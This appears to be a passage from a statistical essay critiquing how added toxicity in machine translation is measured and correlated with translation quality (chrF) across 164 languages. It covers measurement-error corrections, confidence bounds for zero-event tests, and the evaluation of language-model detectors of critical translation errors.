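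A tester can estimate reliability by measuring the same thing twice and correlating the results. *Accounting for Experimental Noise* does this with repeated measurements in yeast and concludes that messenger RNA levels largely determine protein levels. For added toxicity, the tester could split the HolisticBias descriptors into two halves and compute each language's rate on both. But a defective word list would distort both halves in the same way, making the rates look more reliable than they are. Comparing the word list's results with those of a detector that works differently, such as a classifier, would give a more accurate estimate.

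Spearman's formula also assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. In Chinese they probably are related, because the script makes both measurements too low, which pushes r upwards. Saccenti and colleagues extend the formula to shared errors like this. When the two measures have equal error variances, it becomes:

observed r = (true r + s) ÷ (1 + u + s)

Here s is the variance of the shared error and u is the variance of the unrelated error, both as fractions of the true variance. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, a true correlation of -0.30 would appear as (-0.30 + 0.20) ÷ 1.7, or -0.06. Spearman's simpler correction would recover only -0.10.

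Errors can also push the two measures in opposite directions, as they may in languages with many word endings. The s in the numerator then has a minus sign, and a true correlation of +0.10 would appear as -0.06. Until someone measures these errors, we can't know whether the published value is too high or too low.

### Curved relations can give zero

Even with perfect data, r captures only a straight-line trend. In System B above, toxicity depends entirely on chrF, but the rate falls from 2.0% to 0.2% as chrF rises from 20 to 40, then climbs back to 2.0% at 60. The two halves cancel exactly, so r is zero over all five languages, although it is -0.93 among the three with the lowest chrF and +0.93 among the three with the highest. Spearman's rho is also zero over all five, so using ranks does not reveal the relationship either.

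A perfect U shape is unlikely in practice, but a bend is plausible. Toxicity might fall as a system stops confusing basic words, then level off or rise once it has learned enough slang to mistranslate "doff" as an insult. The opposite shape is also possible. A system that translates very badly may copy English words or repeat itself, which would rarely match a list of insults in the target language, so measured toxicity would be highest in languages with middling translation quality.

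Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues report the coefficient without a scatter plot of chrF against toxicity, so readers cannot check whether the relationship is curved. A simple check is to sort the 164 languages by chrF, divide them into five groups of about 33 and compare the groups' average toxicity rates. With a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, each average would have a margin of error of about ±0.2 points, which is precise enough to reveal a pattern like System B's but not a slight curve.

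### The worst languages and the people affected

A correlation gives every language equal weight, however many people use it. Suppose one language has a million translations a day and a toxicity rate of 0.1%, while another has 10,000 translations a day and a rate of 2%. The first produces 1,000 toxic translations a day and the second only 200, but a reader of the second sees toxicity in one translation out of 50 instead of one in 1,000. A developer might reasonably worry about either the daily total or the rate, and r measures neither.

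People who speak the worst-affected languages may also have had few alternatives. According to Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, neither Google's nor Microsoft's translator supported Luo, Tswana, Southwestern Dinka or Tok Pisin in June 2022. These are four of the six languages with rates above 2%. In interviews for the same project, a few speakers of low-resource languages said that toxic or crude translations had made them trust translation systems even less.

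The risk also depends on what a sentence is about. The 218 toxic French translations of "queer" come from roughly 780 sentences, so about 28% were toxic, 150 times the overall French rate. In Kinyarwanda, nearly half the sentences with "queer" became toxic. A language can therefore look unremarkable in a scatter plot even if its translations regularly contain insults aimed at one group of people.

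Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues found that other terms prone to toxic translations included "Black", "foreign-born", "poor" and "with dementia". The pattern varied greatly between languages, and in some, one or two demographic themes accounted for most of the toxicity. A single rate per language and correlations computed from such rates do not show these patterns.

### The low-resource languages at the top of the ranking

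The null result is consistent with the same paper's statement that the languages with the most added toxicity tend to be low-resource, because that statement is about the top of the ranking, while the correlation covers the whole range. "Low-resource" also refers to the amount of training data, which is only loosely related to chrF.

Four of the top six languages are low-resource, which is about what chance would give. Even six out of six would happen by chance 13% of the time, so the top six alone could not have shown that low-resource languages are overrepresented. A better test would be to count the low-resource languages among the 40 most toxic languages, which the published figure shows.

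A pattern among the most toxic languages can also have little effect on r. For example, the six most toxic languages might each have a rate of 3%, while the other 158 average 0.26%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points and no relation to chrF. If all six had a chrF 10 points below average, r over the 164 languages would be about -0.18, still inside the published interval. If four were 10 points below average and two were 10 points above, the two higher scores would offset two of the lower ones, and r would be about -0.06, the published value.

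Testing toxicity against resource level can also give a different result from testing it against chrF. Many low-resource Indian languages have fairly good chrF scores, while Chinese has low scores despite plenty of data. Suppose low-resource languages average 0.42% added toxicity and high-resource ones 0.22%, giving the overall average of 0.36%. With the same standard deviation of 0.6 points, the correlation between resource level and toxicity would be about -0.15. If resource level correlated with chrF at 0.6 and were the only link between chrF and toxicity, chrF would correlate with toxicity at 0.6 × -0.15, or -0.09.

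In this example, low-resource languages have nearly twice the toxicity of the others, yet the correlation with chrF is close to the published one. The paper's two statements are therefore compatible. To show that the first is true, the researchers would need to publish the average toxicity rates of the 117 low-resource and 47 high-resource languages. The difference between those averages would have a margin of error of about ±0.2 points, so the comparison could only just detect the gap in the example.

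### What the null result does count against

The null result is good evidence against using chrF to decide which languages need a toxicity test. The correction for measurement error should be smaller here, because a developer has only the measured chrF scores, errors included, so only the toxicity measurement needs correcting. At a reliability of 0.5, the lower end of the interval becomes -0.33 instead of -0.42. Even if the correlation were -0.33, a developer who tested only the quarter of languages with the lowest chrF would miss about 61% of the quarter with the most added toxicity.

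A curved relation could make chrF more useful than r indicates, but the developer would have to know the shape of the curve beforehand. Finding it would require toxicity tests in many languages, which the developer hoped to avoid.

The toxicity rates, unlike the correlation, do offer some reassurance. HolisticBias was a demanding test, and Catalan still had only 158 confirmed toxic translations among 472,991, or about one in 3,000. A developer could cite that as evidence that added toxicity of the kind on the word list is rare in Catalan. Alastruey and colleagues found rates below 1.5% for all four systems in 2026, but those rates support a weaker claim because the test sentences may not provoke toxic errors.

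If the null result is real, developers can't count on better translation to reduce added toxicity by itself. In the human evaluation by Alastruey and colleagues, their language model scored an average of 3.38 out of 5 over 57 translation directions, against 2.67 for the strongest earlier systems. They describe this as a change from useless to useful for many of the directions, but even that gain would be no reason to expect less added toxicity.

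Better translation could even expose more people to added toxicity. Many of the speakers whom Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues interviewed said they used translation systems irregularly, or had stopped, because the results were poor. If people use an improved system for three times as many translations and its toxicity rate stays the same, it produces three times as many toxic ones.

Even without a correlation across languages, toxicity might still fall when a system improves in one language. In the filtering experiments, removing mismatched training pairs cut toxic hits by about 90% while chrF barely changed, which shows that a developer can reduce toxicity directly.

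### Upper bounds when a test finds nothing

A claim that a system is safe in some language should include an upper bound on the toxicity rate, especially if the test found no toxicity. If the true rate is p and the sentences are independent, the chance of finding nothing in n sentences is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper bound = 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If an event occurs in none of n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. The test portion of FLORES-200 has 1,012 sentences, so even if none of their translations is toxic, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

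A claim about the worst of 164 languages needs more sentences, because one of that many could easily have a clean result by luck. For 95% confidence that every language is below the bound, the 3 in the formula becomes 8.1.

| Sentences per language, none toxic | Upper bound for one language | Upper bound for all 164 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 1,012 | 0.30% | 0.80% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.27% |
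| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.027% |

The upper bound on the true rate of toxicity rises if the test finds any. Native speakers confirmed four toxic translations into Kinyarwanda on FLORES-200, so the true rate could be as high as 0.9%.

These bounds apply only to sentences like those in the test. For Basque, the clean result on FLORES-200 gives a bound of 0.3%, but the confirmed rate on HolisticBias was 1.01%.

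The bounds also assume that the detector misses nothing. It found no added toxicity in the HolisticBias translations into Traditional Chinese, which would put the upper bound at 0.0006%, but native speakers found toxic translations in a small sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The Traditional Chinese test included plenty of sentences, but its detection method was poor.

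Repeated test words weaken the bounds further. In the extreme case, the sentences with a given HolisticBias descriptor all become toxic or all stay harmless. A clean result is then equivalent to only about 600 independent observations, and the upper bound is 0.5%.

Human review should start with the six languages above 2%, none of which native speakers have checked. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen hits in each language would estimate the share that is really toxic to within about 5 percentage points. If reviewers also read 1,500 random unflagged translations per language and found none toxic, the share of missed cases would be at most 0.2%. The six languages would require 11,400 sentences in total, fewer than native speakers read in the original check of eight languages.

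### Detecting critical errors directly

Language models can compare a translation with its source and look for critical errors, including threats and reversed meanings that no word list contains. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested how well this works for translation from English into German. Each model had to decide whether a translation contained a critical error. Some prompts listed introduced, deleted or mistranslated toxicity among the errors to look for, and told the model to accept toxicity that correctly reflected the source.

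The researchers used three datasets. WMT-21 and WMT-22 come from shared tasks at an annual machine translation conference, and SynCED-EnDe 2025 combines artificially altered translations with manual checks. The share of test pairs with errors ranges from 5.5% in WMT-22 (951 of 17,280) to 50% in SynCED-EnDe. It is 30% in WMT-21, according to *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of smaller models.

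Zero-shot prompts gave the models only instructions, and few-shot prompts added eight labelled examples. In the committee condition, a model answered three times and the majority answer counted. The researchers also fine-tuned three models on 171,511 labelled pairs from the training portions of the three datasets, and tested older encoder models such as XLM-R, which classify text but do not generate it.

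The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is Pearson's r between whether a translation has a critical error and whether the model flags it, each coded as yes or no. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Model | Condition | WMT-21 | WMT-22 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large | Encoder | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
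| GPT-4o | Few-shot | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | Committee | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | Zero-shot | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Zero-shot | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Zero-shot | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Fine-tuned | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning helped the smaller models a great deal, but the paper's claim that fine-tuned models beat all baselines is too strong. XLM-R-large did better than two of the three fine-tuned models on WMT-21, and GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, did better than all three on SynCED-EnDe.

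Differences between datasets matter more for a safety claim. The best score is 0.97 on SynCED-EnDe and 0.51 on WMT-21, which Chopra and colleagues attribute to subtler changes of meaning in WMT-21. A developer who tested a detector only on SynCED-EnDe would greatly overestimate how well it catches these subtler errors. *How Small Can You Go?* found a similar gap for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, whose best scores were 0.88 on SynCED-EnDe and 0.39 on WMT-21.

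None of these scores shows how well a model detects added toxicity, because the paper does not report results separately by error type. Added toxicity is also far rarer than the errors in these datasets, so false alarms are a much bigger problem. The published scores of the best WMT-21 model are consistent with a detector that finds about 65% of critical errors and wrongly flags 15% of the other translations. For the best WMT-22 model, the figures are roughly 91% and 0.5%. The next table applies these rates to 100,000 translations, 360 of which contain added toxicity.

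| Detector performance as on | Toxic translations found | Other translations flagged | Share of flags that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-21 | 234 | about 15,000 | 1.5% |
| WMT-22 | 328 | about 520 | 39% |

Counting every flag as toxic would give a toxicity rate of 15% in the first case and 0.85% in the second, but the true rate is 0.36%. Even the better detector is therefore unsuitable for measuring toxicity by itself. It could still save reviewers a lot of work, because they would find 328 of the 360 toxic translations by reading about 850 instead of 100,000. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged translations to estimate how many the detector missed.

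Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In *How Small Can You Go?*, a model with a billion parameters took 0.4 seconds per sentence on a laptop. At that speed, one laptop could screen all 77.6 million translations of the 164-language test in about a year, and a few hundred could do it in a day or two. The leading models of 2026 are also far more capable than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and would probably find more of the subtle errors in German.

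All three datasets cover only English-to-German translation, however, and German is one of the best-resourced languages. Before using such a detector for Luo or Southwestern Dinka, a tester would need to have native speakers label translations in those languages as toxic or harmless, then measure how many of the toxic ones the detector misses.
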